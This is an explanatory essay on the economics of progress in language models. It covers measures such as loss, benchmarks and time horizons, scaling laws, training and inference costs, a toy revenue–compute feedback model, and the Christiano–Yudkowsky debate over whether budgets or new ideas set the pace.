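# Economic drivers of the pace of progress in natural language processing

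## What counts as progress in language modelling and what it costs

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language, in tasks such as translation, speech transcription, document search and question answering. Work on it began with machine translation in the 1950s, and for most of the decades since then researchers built a separate tool for each task. A single kind of program, the language model, now handles most of these tasks. A language model learns to predict text, and its makers then train it further to follow instructions, write code and carry out long tasks on a computer. The pace of progress in NLP therefore depends mostly on how fast language models improve. These models are expensive to build and bring in a lot of revenue, which is why several accounts of their progress are economic.

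### How one model took over many tasks

*NLP commercialisation in the last 25 years* (Dale, 2019) divides the commercial field into six areas: machine translation, speech technology, dialogue systems, text analytics (sorting documents and extracting facts from them), text generation and writing aids. Firms and methods differed between areas. Systran, founded in 1968, sold translation software that used large collections of hand-written rules. Speech researchers adopted statistical methods in the 1970s, though in 1990 the dictation program Dragon Dictate still cost $9,000 and could only recognise words spoken one at a time. Web translation became statistical in 2007 with Google Translate. General techniques eventually spread, and Dale found deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on examples) arriving in several of the six areas. But firms had to build each product separately,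 and improving a grammar checker did not improve a dictation program.

*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 NLP researchers, most of them academics and the rest from industry, about how the field had changed. Interviewees traced the habit of competing on shared tests to the 1990s, after the release of the Penn Treebank, a body of text with its grammar marked up. One recalled that the field spent about 20 years getting better at labelling words by part of speech. Pre-training broke this pattern. A team trains one large network on a mass of general text, and anyone can then adapt it to a particular task with a modest number of examples. Later models often need only a description of the task.

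Some interviewees thought scale alone was a poor way to make progress. One called it "a reliable recipe" in which adding resources produces more useful behaviour. If that is right, money affects the pace of progress much more directly than it did when the obstacle was a lack of good ideas about parsing. A single large investment can also improve translation, dictation and programming help at once.

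Developers train a modern model in two stages, and the measures below depend on the difference. In pretraining, they run the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips while it learns from enormous amounts of text and other material (Bengio, Clare et al., *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). They then refine the model in post-training. A large part of this stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, such as correct answers to maths problems, and penalises bad ones.

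### Measuring progress

The most basic measure is loss, or how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. Loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns in this way to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the test text. A model that was always certain and always right would score zero. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, expresses the same quantity on another scale.

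OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published its models' losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and later models have gone below 0.8, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the right next token a probability of about 37 per cent, on a geometric average. The probability is 40 per cent at a loss of 0.91 and 45 per cent at 0.8. Pachocki wants developers to adopt loss as a shared measure, even though these steps look small, because he thinks most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor.

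Most people encounter progress as benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, and the score is usually the share that a model gets right. Benchmarks are easy to understand, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that most saturate within years or even months of their introduction. Every good model then scores near the top, and the test can no longer distinguish between them. Some scores are also inflated because the questions were in the training data. And models tend to do better on tests than in practice. Bengio and colleagues warn that a score of 90 per cent on a programming benchmark does not mean a model can build working software.

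Combined indices are one way to deal with saturation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits a statistical model that places the ability of every AI model and the difficulty of every benchmark on one scale. If an old model and a middling one both took an easy test, and the middling one and a new one both took a hard test, the middling model's results link the two tests, so the method can compare the old model with the new one. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other indices combine results from a short list of tests; version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, described on Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI* page, used nine. The choice of tests affects the results. The Epoch scale also has no natural zero, so one can say that the index is rising twice as fast as before, but not that one model is 10 per cent more capable than another.

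The time horizon has an easily understood unit, the time a skilled person takes to do a task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a set rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. Bengio and colleagues put the horizon of the best systems of 2025 at just over two hours for 50 per cent success but only 25 minutes for 80 per cent. The horizon had been doubling about every seven months, part of an exponential trend that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, date back to 2019. The test tasks are tidier than real work, with no missing information and no one to coordinate with, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do two hours of an engineer's job.

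These measures can disagree badly, and loss is the usual odd one out. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss describes the raw model after pretraining and does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. He set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, in figures that Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports:

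| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Three models with nearly the same loss differ by 22 points, and GPT-4.5, which has the lowest loss of the four, scores below both o1 and o3. Those two are reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through intermediate steps before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan takes this to mean that a low loss guarantees a certain level of capability, while a higher loss does not rule much out.

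The date when progress sped up depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90 per cent acceleration in its index in April 2024, and a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizon that October. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed when reasoning models arrived around that time. GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Early in 2026, the loss began to fall about seven times faster, according to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026).

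The loss figures also have weaknesses. They cover 13 models from one company, which tested them on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Other labs use different test data and split text into tokens differently, so one can compare the shapes of two labs' curves but not their heights. Loss is also awkward for economic questions, because it is the measure that follows a simple formula, but customers pay for something closer to what the index and the time horizon capture.

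### Compute, algorithms and data

Progress in language modelling depends on three technical inputs. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same performance with less compute. For example, GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still beat it on a range of benchmarks. Data is the text, images and other material that a model learns from, some of which now comes from other models.

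Training compute, dataset size and algorithmic efficiency have all grown quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute has grown about fivefold a year for the models that use the most of it, and that training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Estimates of the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency range from twofold to sixfold, which shows how hard it is to measure. The highest figure, from Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, means that each year developers need about one-sixth as much training compute to reach the same capability.

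The yearly gains from compute and algorithms multiply. Five times the operations, each two to six times as effective, comes to 10 to 30 times more "effective" compute every year. Multiplying by data growth as well would count it twice, because the compute figure already includes it. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) sets out that training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the amount of data. So if compute rises fivefold and data 2.5-fold, models can double in size. This is only rough, since the growth rates for compute and data do not describe exactly the same set of models.

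A scaling law is a fitted formula that ties loss to these inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is compute, though model size or data can take its place. L∞ is the floor, which the loss cannot go below however much compute is used. A is a constant, and α determines how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. In language models α is often small. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove only about 11 per cent of the gap between the current loss and the floor. Such small returns are the basis for the view that progress must get more expensive.

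*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early systematic study whose lead author was the same Jared Kaplan, fitted separate power laws for model size, data and compute, without a floor. A common later version puts size N and data D into one formula:

L(N, D) = L∞ + a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

The two shrinking terms show why developers have to increase both model size and training data. A model that is too small cannot make use of more data, and a large model stays undertrained if it has too little.

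Scaling laws are only curves fitted to experiments, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* cautions that their exponents are not necessarily universal. The laws also describe only the raw model, before post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, which examines thousands of publicly released models, notes that two teams with the same budget can end up with models of very different capabilities after post-training. A company can use a scaling law to estimate what loss a given sum will buy, but not what the finished model will be able to do or what anyone will pay for it.

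### Fixed costs, running costs and revenue

Training is a fixed cost that a developer pays once for each model, however many people use it. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the compute for one frontier training run at about $500 million, and expected the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. Developers also pay for the compute used in experiments before the final run. Research and development as a whole accounts for most of what AI companies spend on compute.

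Inference, which means running the finished model, uses chips and electricity for every question. Companies usually charge for it by the million tokens. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-5 nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, at $0.05 per million, though the cost behind that price may be higher or lower. A $500 million training run costs $500 per user if the model has a million users and $5 per user if it has a hundred million, but the cost of answering each user's questions does not fall just because there are more users. Reasoning models make inference a more important cost because they generate long stretches of intermediate text before they answer.

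News reports usually give a company's income as run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Willison (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, puts Anthropic's at $47 billion in May 2026 and $65 billion in July. If the company multiplied one month's sales by twelve, it took in about $3.9 billion in May and $5.4 billion in July. Its booked revenue, which is what it actually earned over the previous twelve months, must have been well below $65 billion. The faster a company grows, the wider this gap becomes. Run-rate revenue helps show where demand is heading, but comparing it with a year's actual spending makes the business look healthier than it is.

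### The economic arguments

Three economic arguments hold that progress in language models should speed up:

- Better models earn more money, and the money pays for still better models. (At OpenAI, Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, describes a related loop, in which better models make better products, and these bring more demand, usage and learning that help the company improve the whole system.)
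- A developer can copy a trained model cheaply to any number of users, so a growing market justifies an ever larger outlay on training.
- The stock of data to learn from keeps growing, and models that learn from more of it get better.

If these forces govern the pace of progress, we should be able to predict something about next year's models from this year's revenue, spending and prices. This test is hard to pass, because a force can be real but too weak, slow or irregular to support a forecast.

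## The view that commercial returns set the pace

One view is that language models improve as fast as customers and investors will pay for. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defended a general version of this view in a 2021 written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to advance in sudden jumps. Both thought much of their disagreement depended on whether advanced AI is more like an innovation or an industry.

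### Innovations and industries

An innovation, in this sense, is something that only a few people are working on. It can improve in leaps because nobody has tried the easy improvements yet. An industry pays thousands of people to improve its products, and they have already found most of the easy improvements. The remaining ones are small, but there are so many that the products improve fairly steadily. Christiano thinks innovations usually turn into industries before they matter much. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was a leap, but it had to get a lot better before it was important, and building aeroplanes became more like an industry as that happened.

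In 2021, Christiano already considered deep learning an industry. He thought new ideas still appeared, but more and more of them helped only about as much as a modest increase in model size. He thought this was nearly true even of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He estimated that an older design with routine fixes lagged behind it by a factor of only about three.

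The hardest case for Christiano was the board game Go, where DeepMind's programs went from strong amateur level to beating the best humans within a few years. He first put the later program AlphaZero five or six years ahead of the previous trend, then raised his best guess to about ten. He still thought Go fitted his view, because hardly anyone had spent money on it before DeepMind brought in a large team and far more computing power. He saw slow, laborious progress in translation, image recognition and self-driving cars, which many people were working on.

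He had made a financial version of the argument in 2018. Suppose someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much, trained an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and collected six months of enormous profits. So profitable weaker systems should come before very powerful ones. The argument assumes that investors notice the opportunity and that customers can buy the product, both of which Yudkowsky doubts.

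If Christiano is right, forecasting progress largely means forecasting budgets. A forecaster would measure how much improvement past effort produced, estimate how fast effort will grow, and combine the two.

A weakness of the distinction is that it depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. Hardly anyone was building heavier-than-air machines when the Wright brothers started, but many people were working on flight if balloons and airships count. After any surprise, a defender can say that the field was small after all. The view is safest for broad fields, where progress averages out across many separate lines of work. It gives much less reason to expect steady progress in any one line.

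### Larger markets and more invention

Economists had argued for decades about a similar question, whether invention follows the progress of science or follows money. Schmookler (1962), in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, treated inventions as having a supply, which depends on what people know and how many of them have the right skills, and a demand, which depends on expected profit. He compared patents with investment in four American industries: railways, farming, paper making and oil refining.

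His best data were for railways. Over about a century, railway patents rose and fell with investment in railways and with the price of railway shares, which he used as a measure of expected profit. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. All three then went into a long decline as road transport took over.

Schmookler looked for signs that inventions had caused the investment. Patents usually turned up or down one to three years after investment did. Since the patent office took a year or two to grant a patent, he concluded that invention and investment probably moved together. He also considered whether each wave of invention set off the next wave of investment, but the lengths of the waves did not fit. For example, a 14-year wave of patents coincided with a 13-year wave of investment, and the next wave of investment lasted 23 years. Scientific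 discoveries played no obvious part in triggering the important inventions in these industries, although oil refining and paper making clearly needed chemistry. Schmookler called his findings tentative. Scherer, in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, repeated the comparison with patents from 443 American corporations and found lower but still substantial correlations.

Correlations of this kind are hard to interpret because better products also create bigger markets. This is a serious problem for language models, whose sales have grown along with their abilities. Acemoglu and Linn (2003), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem for medicines by using changes in the age of the American population. They held fixed how much people of each age spend on each type of drug, and varied only the number of people of each age. An ageing population buys more of the drugs that old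 people need, regardless of which drugs chemists have discovered. When the potential market for a type of drug grew by 1 per cent, the number of new drugs of that type rose by 4 to 6 per cent. That figure includes generic copies, but Acemoglu and Linn (2004) found a rise of about 5 per cent for non-generic drugs alone.

Their model explains why. Firms keep adding research on a type of drug until more of it would no longer pay. This gives the equation

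z = π − r/δ

where z is research spending, π is the yearly profit from owning the best drug, r is the interest rate and δ is the number of discoveries that a unit of research spending brings. Profit rises with the size of the market, so a bigger market draws more research. Science matters too, through δ, because research that is more productive is worth doing in a smaller market. Drug makers responded most to the current market and to the market five to ten years ahead, which suggests that they were acting on demand they could foresee.

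Two other drug studies set limits on this result. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, studied Medicare Part D, which enlarged the market for some drugs by extending drug insurance for older Americans. They found no effect over the following decade on biomedical research, the earlier scientific work that drug development draws on. Garthwaite, Sachs and Stern, in *Which Markets Don’t Drive Pharmaceutical Innovation?*, found that expansions of Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for poorer Americans, led to no extra research and development. They suggest this may be because Medicaid pays so little for drugs.

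If revenue draws research into language models, as it seems to for other products, a hundred million people using a free chatbot will draw much less research than a smaller number of companies paying well for one. Revenue might also speed up the development of known methods but not the discovery of the basic ideas behind them. I think the evidence that money draws invention is good, but nearly all of it concerns products that firms already roughly knew how to develop.

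### From revenue to compute to better models

The case of language models goes further than that of the drug makers, because revenue from a better model can buy the compute for an even better one. Josh You and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI call this the compute feedback loop in *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026).

Revenue can also grow through diffusion, as more people adopt existing models. You and Bye think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow. If each improvement in the models starts a new wave of adoption, progress will keep producing the money for more progress. But if customers are mostly catching up with one technology, revenue growth will slow once they have caught up, and this loop will weaken.

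The last step, from compute to better models, needs its own argument, since a company could spend its money on researchers or data instead. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, argues that the other inputs depend on compute to work. On algorithms, it follows the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who wrote in 2019 that general methods that can use more computation win in the long run. The transformer and pretraining, for example, mattered largely because they let researchers use far more compute. There is also some evidence that researchers need a lot of compute to develop new methods.

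On this view, compute can produce more data. The Chinese company DeepSeek started training its reasoning model R1 with an estimated tens of millions of tokens of problems written by people and ended up with trillions of tokens of generated text to learn from. Epoch AI also thought in 2025 that existing public text, images, video and audio would last for at least a few more years of growth.

Reasoning models fit this view awkwardly, because their large gains at nearly the same pretraining loss look more like the result of a new idea than of a bigger budget. Epoch AI replies that many researchers had seen the need for something of the kind, that it worked only once the underlying models were large enough, and that adding compute to reinforcement learning improves the results further. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that compute was necessary, but much weaker grounds for thinking that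 it determined when the breakthrough came. Epoch AI accepts that such breakthroughs are hard to predict, and that capabilities could improve faster than it forecasts if compute turns out not to be the bottleneck.

### How strong the loop has to be

A loop of this kind can keep growth going at a steady rate or make it faster and faster. Which of these happens depends on how much extra revenue a company gets from extra compute, and a toy model makes the condition exact. Suppose a company spends a fixed share s of each year's revenue R on the next year's research compute C, at a price p per unit:

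C(next year) = s × R(this year) / p(next year)

Suppose also that revenue depends on research compute in this way, where k is a constant:

R = k × C^e

The exponent e is the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute. To double its revenue, a company needs four times the compute if e is 0.5 and twice the compute if e is 1.

Now let g be the factor by which compute grows in a year, and f the factor by which falling prices increase the compute that a dollar buys. Dividing each year's equation by that of the year before gives

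g(next year) = f × g(this year)^e

If e is below 1, growth settles down at the rate where g is the same in both years:

g = f^(1/(1−e))

If prices fall by 30 per cent a year, a dollar buys 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as much compute each year. With e at 0.5, the power is 2 and compute grows about twofold a year. With e at 0.8, the power is 5 and compute grows about sixfold. The 30 per cent is only an example. Epoch AI found that the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen about 1.3-fold a year, which is a price fall of about 23 per cent, and this makes a big difference when e is high:

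| Elasticity e | Yearly growth in compute if prices fall 30% | Yearly growth in compute if prices fall 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no loop) | 1.4× | 1.3× |
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 1.7× |
| 0.8 | 5.9× | 3.7× |
| 0.9 | 35× | 14× |
| 1 or more | keeps accelerating | keeps accelerating |

As long as e is below 1, the loop only amplifies the effect of falling prices. Cheaper chips mean more compute, which brings in more revenue, which buys more compute, but each round adds less than the one before. If prices stopped falling, f would be 1 and growth would eventually stop. Growth also slows after a boom. With e at 0.5 and prices falling by 30 per cent a year, a company's compute would grow 3.2-fold in the year after a fivefold increase, then 2.6-fold, then 2.3-fold.

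At e = 1, the growth factor rises by 43 per cent every year, so a doubling in one year would be followed by 2.9-fold growth in the next and 4.1-fold growth in the year after. If e is above 1, growth that has already started speeds up even if prices stay constant.

*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, contains an argument that e is near 1. A company with twice as much compute can run twice as many copies of its model, which should earn it almost twice as much. It also has twice as much compute for training, so each copy should be better. Epoch AI points out that, within limits, a developer can use extra training compute to get the same output from less inference. The argument is about all of a company's compute, but it also applies to research compute if the company keeps the same split of chips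 between research and customers.

The weak point of this view is demand. A company that wants to sell twice as much output will usually have to lower its price, because customers have already bought the output they value most. How far the price has to fall depends on how many well-paid tasks the next model can take over, which scaling laws do not predict.

Published growth rates do not settle the matter. By Epoch AI's figures, revenue roughly tripled each year while the compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold, which would put e at about 0.7 to 0.8. But according to You and Bye, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic then more than quadrupled in 2025, which would put e at about 0.9 or higher if compute grew at the same rate as before. Neither value is a proper estimate, because the toy model credits all of the revenue to compute, when some of it came from diffusion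 and better algorithms.

### What the toy model omits

Algorithmic progress is easy to add. Suppose better methods make each unit of compute a times as effective every year, and customers pay for the improvement just as they would if it had come from more compute. Growth then settles at

g = (f × a^e)^(1/(1−e))

If prices fall by 30 per cent a year, e is 0.5 and algorithms bring a threefold yearly gain, compute grows about sixfold a year, compared with twofold without the algorithmic gain. If e is 0.8, compute grows nearly 500-fold a year, which is far faster than its actual growth. So if algorithms are improving this fast, either e is well below 0.8 or companies fail to turn most of the improvement into revenue.

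Competition is a good reason they might fail. When several companies find similar improvements around the same time, each has to cut its prices, and customers get most of the benefit. Competition also makes e look different for one company than for the industry, because a company with a slightly better model can take customers from its rivals. Its own revenue may then rise very steeply with compute while total revenue hardly moves. Anthropic's recent growth came partly from catching up with and overtaking OpenAI, which is why You and Bye add the two together. On the other hand, fear of falling behind may push every company to spend a larger share of its revenue on research. It is hard to say which effect is bigger.

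This view's most important omission is outside investors. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown rapidly since 2010. For most of that time, language models earned almost nothing. Even GPT-3, released in 2020, brought OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year, according to You and Bye. Sales cannot explain growth that began when there were almost none. Investors were paying for revenue they expected later, much as drug makers responded to markets five to ten years away.

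The broader claim that commercial returns drive progress survives if it includes expected returns, but these can change suddenly and be wrong for years. A company with willing investors can spend far more than it earns, but if they lose confidence, it may have to cut back while its sales are still growing.

The model also assumes that the companies cannot affect the price of compute. This was reasonable while they used a small part of the world's supply. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to take a much larger share within a few years, after which their compute could grow only about as fast as total production. Some of any additional revenue would then go into bidding up the price of the same chips.

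### What would count against the view

Christiano's version would be weakened if a small team with little money made a large advance in language models that the big companies had missed. He allows that this happens sometimes, but it should be rare in a field with so much money, and rarer as the field grows. Repeated cases would suggest that ideas matter more than budgets.

Sudden jumps in the value of a product would also count against his view. In 2021 he guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, would quickly reach some level of revenue below $10 million a year and then roughly double every year. Coding tools have earned far more than that. You and Bye suggest that revenue surged in 2026 because coding agents had crossed a threshold of usefulness around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If they are right, a fairly ordinary improvement in capability produced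 a very large increase in revenue, which is evidence against the idea that value grows smoothly. The increase is still consistent with the feedback loop, since the companies now have much more money to spend on compute.

The loop itself would look weak if, for several years, models kept improving at the same rate after revenue and investment had slowed, or if a boom in spending brought no faster improvement. Defenders of the view could always reply that investors were looking further ahead, so no result could prove them wrong unless they said beforehand how much spending they expected and how much progress it should bring.

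Better evidence would come from something that changes the market without changing the technology, as population ageing did for medicines. For instance, a government might bar a developer from selling to a large group of customers for reasons unrelated to the quality of its models. If the developer then bought less compute and its later models fell behind, that would be good evidence for the loop. If investors made up the lost revenue, sales would matter less than the loop implies. If the developer bought less compute but its models kept pace, the link from compute to progress would be in doubt.

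## The view that new ideas set the pace and economics does not foresee them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's opponent in the 2021 debate, thinks the commercial view requires too much of investors. They would have to notice each profitable weaker system, pay for it and get it to customers before anyone builds the stronger one. He thinks a few people instead find an idea that works surprisingly well, and the money to scale it up comes later. If he is right, someone who forecasts progress from budgets would learn about the resulting jump in capability at about the same time as everyone else.

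### Late investors and worthless precursors

Yudkowsky's main example was the fall in share prices in September 2021 over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company. The fall came during his online debate with Christiano and Cotra, several weeks after he had read about the troubles. He thought investors had also reacted late to Covid and the mortgage crisis. Far more people can trade shares than can start a chip company, so if investors react late and suddenly even in the stock market, he saw no reason to expect them to make AI progress smooth.

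Christiano replied that the market had drifted down 2.5 per cent over the two weeks before it dropped 1.5 per cent. Yudkowsky said that moves of this size were noise and that he meant the wider swings around Evergrande itself. A bigger problem with the example is that share prices are supposed to jump when news arrives, because anyone could make easy money from a fall they saw coming. Technology takes time and work to develop, so it can improve smoothly even when investors change their minds overnight. The fact that markets often react late is better evidence for Yudkowsky's view than the fact that they move suddenly. Investors paid for most of the growth in training compute before language models earned much, so if they overlook a promising method, nobody will be able to foresee it from the amount spent on it.

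Yudkowsky also argues that a system that almost works can have far less impact than one that works. In a discussion with Christiano a week earlier, he disputed the assumption that a system with 95 per cent of the technology should have at least 10 per cent of the impact. He asked which company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also knew of no cryptocurrency that had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was good enough to start replacing other methods, but the first AlphaFold was not. A self-driving car that copes with 99 per cent of situations is worth almost nothing in an ordinary city. In 2021 he thought GPT-3 had few uses for much the same reason.

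Christiano thought GPT-3's main problem was that it was dumb, not that it failed to cover every case. If he was right, each improvement should make a model somewhat more useful, whereas on Yudkowsky's account most of the value arrives when the model can handle the last few cases. Companies have since earned a lot of money from language models that still make plenty of mistakes. Self-driving cars are a poor guide to chatbots because a user can discard a bad paragraph, while a passenger has no such chance to reject a bad turn. They may be a better guide to agents that work for hours without anyone checking them.

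Amazon and Bitcoin support this view less than they seem to. They show that the second-best product can end up with very little of a market, not that the market appeared from nowhere. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he allows that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to a breakthrough, even if no single company with most of Amazon's ideas had a tenth of its success.

Yudkowsky also distrusts smooth graphs, because people can choose what to plot after they know what happened. Home computers became much faster between 1990 and 2000 but not, in his experience, between 2010 and 2020, and people kept Moore's Law looking steady by changing the axes. The researcher Carl Shulman replied in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* that a research group called AI Impacts had assembled many historical datasets specifically to look for big jumps. Nuclear weapons were an extreme case, but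 Shulman saw no instance in measurable software progress of ten years of gains arriving in one. This is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, because the group was looking for jumps. However, it could only search where someone had kept measurements, and Yudkowsky thinks the important changes are often ones that nobody was measuring.

### Go

The best-documented jump in the debate came in the board game Go, and Christiano himself supplied most of the figures. They are in Elo points, a rating scale that predicts how often one player beats another. According to Christiano (in Christiano and colleagues), Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the old rate. It took only about five, so AlphaZero was about 11 years ahead of the earlier trend.

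Christiano then lowered the estimate, because at least two of those years came from using more powerful hardware during play, and because ratings from games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences at the top. That left seven to nine years, though his overall best guess was about ten.

Yudkowsky wrongly suspected that someone had chosen a favorable unit, because Christiano had first counted in "stones", the handicap that Go players give one another. Christiano was using "stone" to mean a fixed number of Elo points, and the graph behind his trend dated from 2014, before any of DeepMind's results. The graph was fair, but it did not help his case much because it showed a jump of about a decade's progress.

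Christiano attributes the jump to a lack of earlier investment in Go. His is the better explanation, and Yudkowsky's own account partly supports it. Very little of what went into AlphaGo was new, if you count standard network parts and Google's chips. So the jump seems to have depended more on a well-funded team deciding to try than on a brilliant idea.

Shulman does not show that anyone could have foreseen the jump. Go programs had almost no market, so a forecaster in 2013 could not have learned from sales figures that DeepMind was about to spend heavily on them. Shulman did bet on AlphaGo to beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly because of the old trend and the increase in spending. He also relied on an early version's win over the professional Fan Hui and on his own guess about how DeepMind decided when to arrange a match. His forecast was good, but it predicted the end of a jump that had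 already begun.

### From statistical to neural translation

Machine translation is a harder case for the commercial view, because a large company was already spending money on it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) begins its history in 2005, when Franz Och of Google showed a conference audience that his system kept improving as he gave it more text. His statistical system learned from translated documents which phrases corresponded, and used counts of short word sequences to choose fluent wording. By 2007 Google was training a language model based on such counts on two trillion tokens.

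In statistical machine translation, accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the training text doubled. A forecaster could therefore estimate how much text and computing power the next few years' budgets would buy, and predict accuracy from the number of doublings. The pattern held for about a decade. Then, within two years, neural systems came to dominate the field's annual competitions, and in 2016 Google Translate switched to them. Research on the statistical method declined quickly.

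The winning ideas had been around for years. In 1997 researchers proposed a network that encodes a sentence and then decodes it into another language, and in 2006 others put a neural language model into a statistical translation system, but few people followed up on either idea. Saphra and colleagues attribute the ideas' later success to better hardware. Graphics chips had become powerful enough to train large networks, and they suited neural methods far better than they suited the older methods. Researchers revived the 1997 design in 2013, and a paper that returned to the 2006 idea won a major prize in 2014.

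This history fits neither man's view well. The ideas had existed for years before cheap parallel computing made them useful, so a flash of insight does not explain the timing. But the spending that mattered went into a different product. Someone who tracked Google's translation budget would have expected the amount of text to double a few more times. To foresee the change, they would have had to track the price of graphics chips and guess which neglected method would benefit from them.

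The size of the jump is also hard to measure. Saphra and colleagues show that the winners changed abruptly, but they do not convert the improvement into years of ordinary progress, which Christiano did for Go. When Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a later step, the transformer, in November 2021, Christiano thought it barely showed on a graph of translation quality over time. Yudkowsky answered that an earlier technique for training deep networks had probably not shown up either, but that modern results would be very hard to get without the methods that came after it. Both can be right, since an idea may barely affect the curve in the year it appears and still be the reason the curve keeps rising five years later. A forecaster who extends the curve is therefore assuming that new ideas will keep arriving at the usual rate.

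Christiano and Yudkowsky also tried some predictions for 2024. Christiano's middle guess was live translation about as good as an above-average bilingual person typing as fast as they could, at around a cent a word. He expected it to come from a boring method, which was to train a big language model and then refine it on translated sentences. Yudkowsky also thought very good translation was within reach, because GPT-3 seemed to understand text well enough. But he guessed that only about 300 programmers were working on translation, few of them on new ideas, and that people could go on missing the opportunity for a long time. General language models now do much of this work, using a method as boring as Christiano expected, and they arrived without the long delay Yudkowsky had thought possible.

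### GPT-3 and the Penn Treebank

People disagreed about whether GPT-3 was a jump in progress. A commenter on the 2021 debate had charted language models' perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a collection of marked-up text that researchers also used as a prediction test. GPT-3 broke visibly but modestly from the trend, reaching a score that the field would have reached a year or two later at its ordinary rate of progress. Christiano estimated that OpenAI had spent about a hundred times as much on GPT-3 as on GPT-2, so on this reading the extra spending had bought a short lead.

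The writer Gwern thought this was a precise answer to the wrong question. People cared about GPT-3 because it could pick up a task from a few examples, not because of its Penn Treebank score, and the graph had given no reason to expect that ability at that point. He asked how anyone could tell from the line when a model would be able to hack computers, or how low perplexity would have to go to support a multi-billion-dollar company. He also objected to treating the trend as an explanation. In his view, a smooth trend consists of many separate methods, each of which improves quickly and then levels off, and it continues only if someone finds the next one.

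Defenders of the trend could reasonably reply that none of them had predicted GPT-3's abilities would not appear, so the abilities did not refute them. A Google study of chatbots had also found that people rated answers as steadily more sensible and specific as perplexity fell. Developers increase model size in large steps, so a skill that improves smoothly with size can still go from useless to fairly good between one model and the next. This could explain why some skills seemed to arrive suddenly, with arithmetic the usual example.

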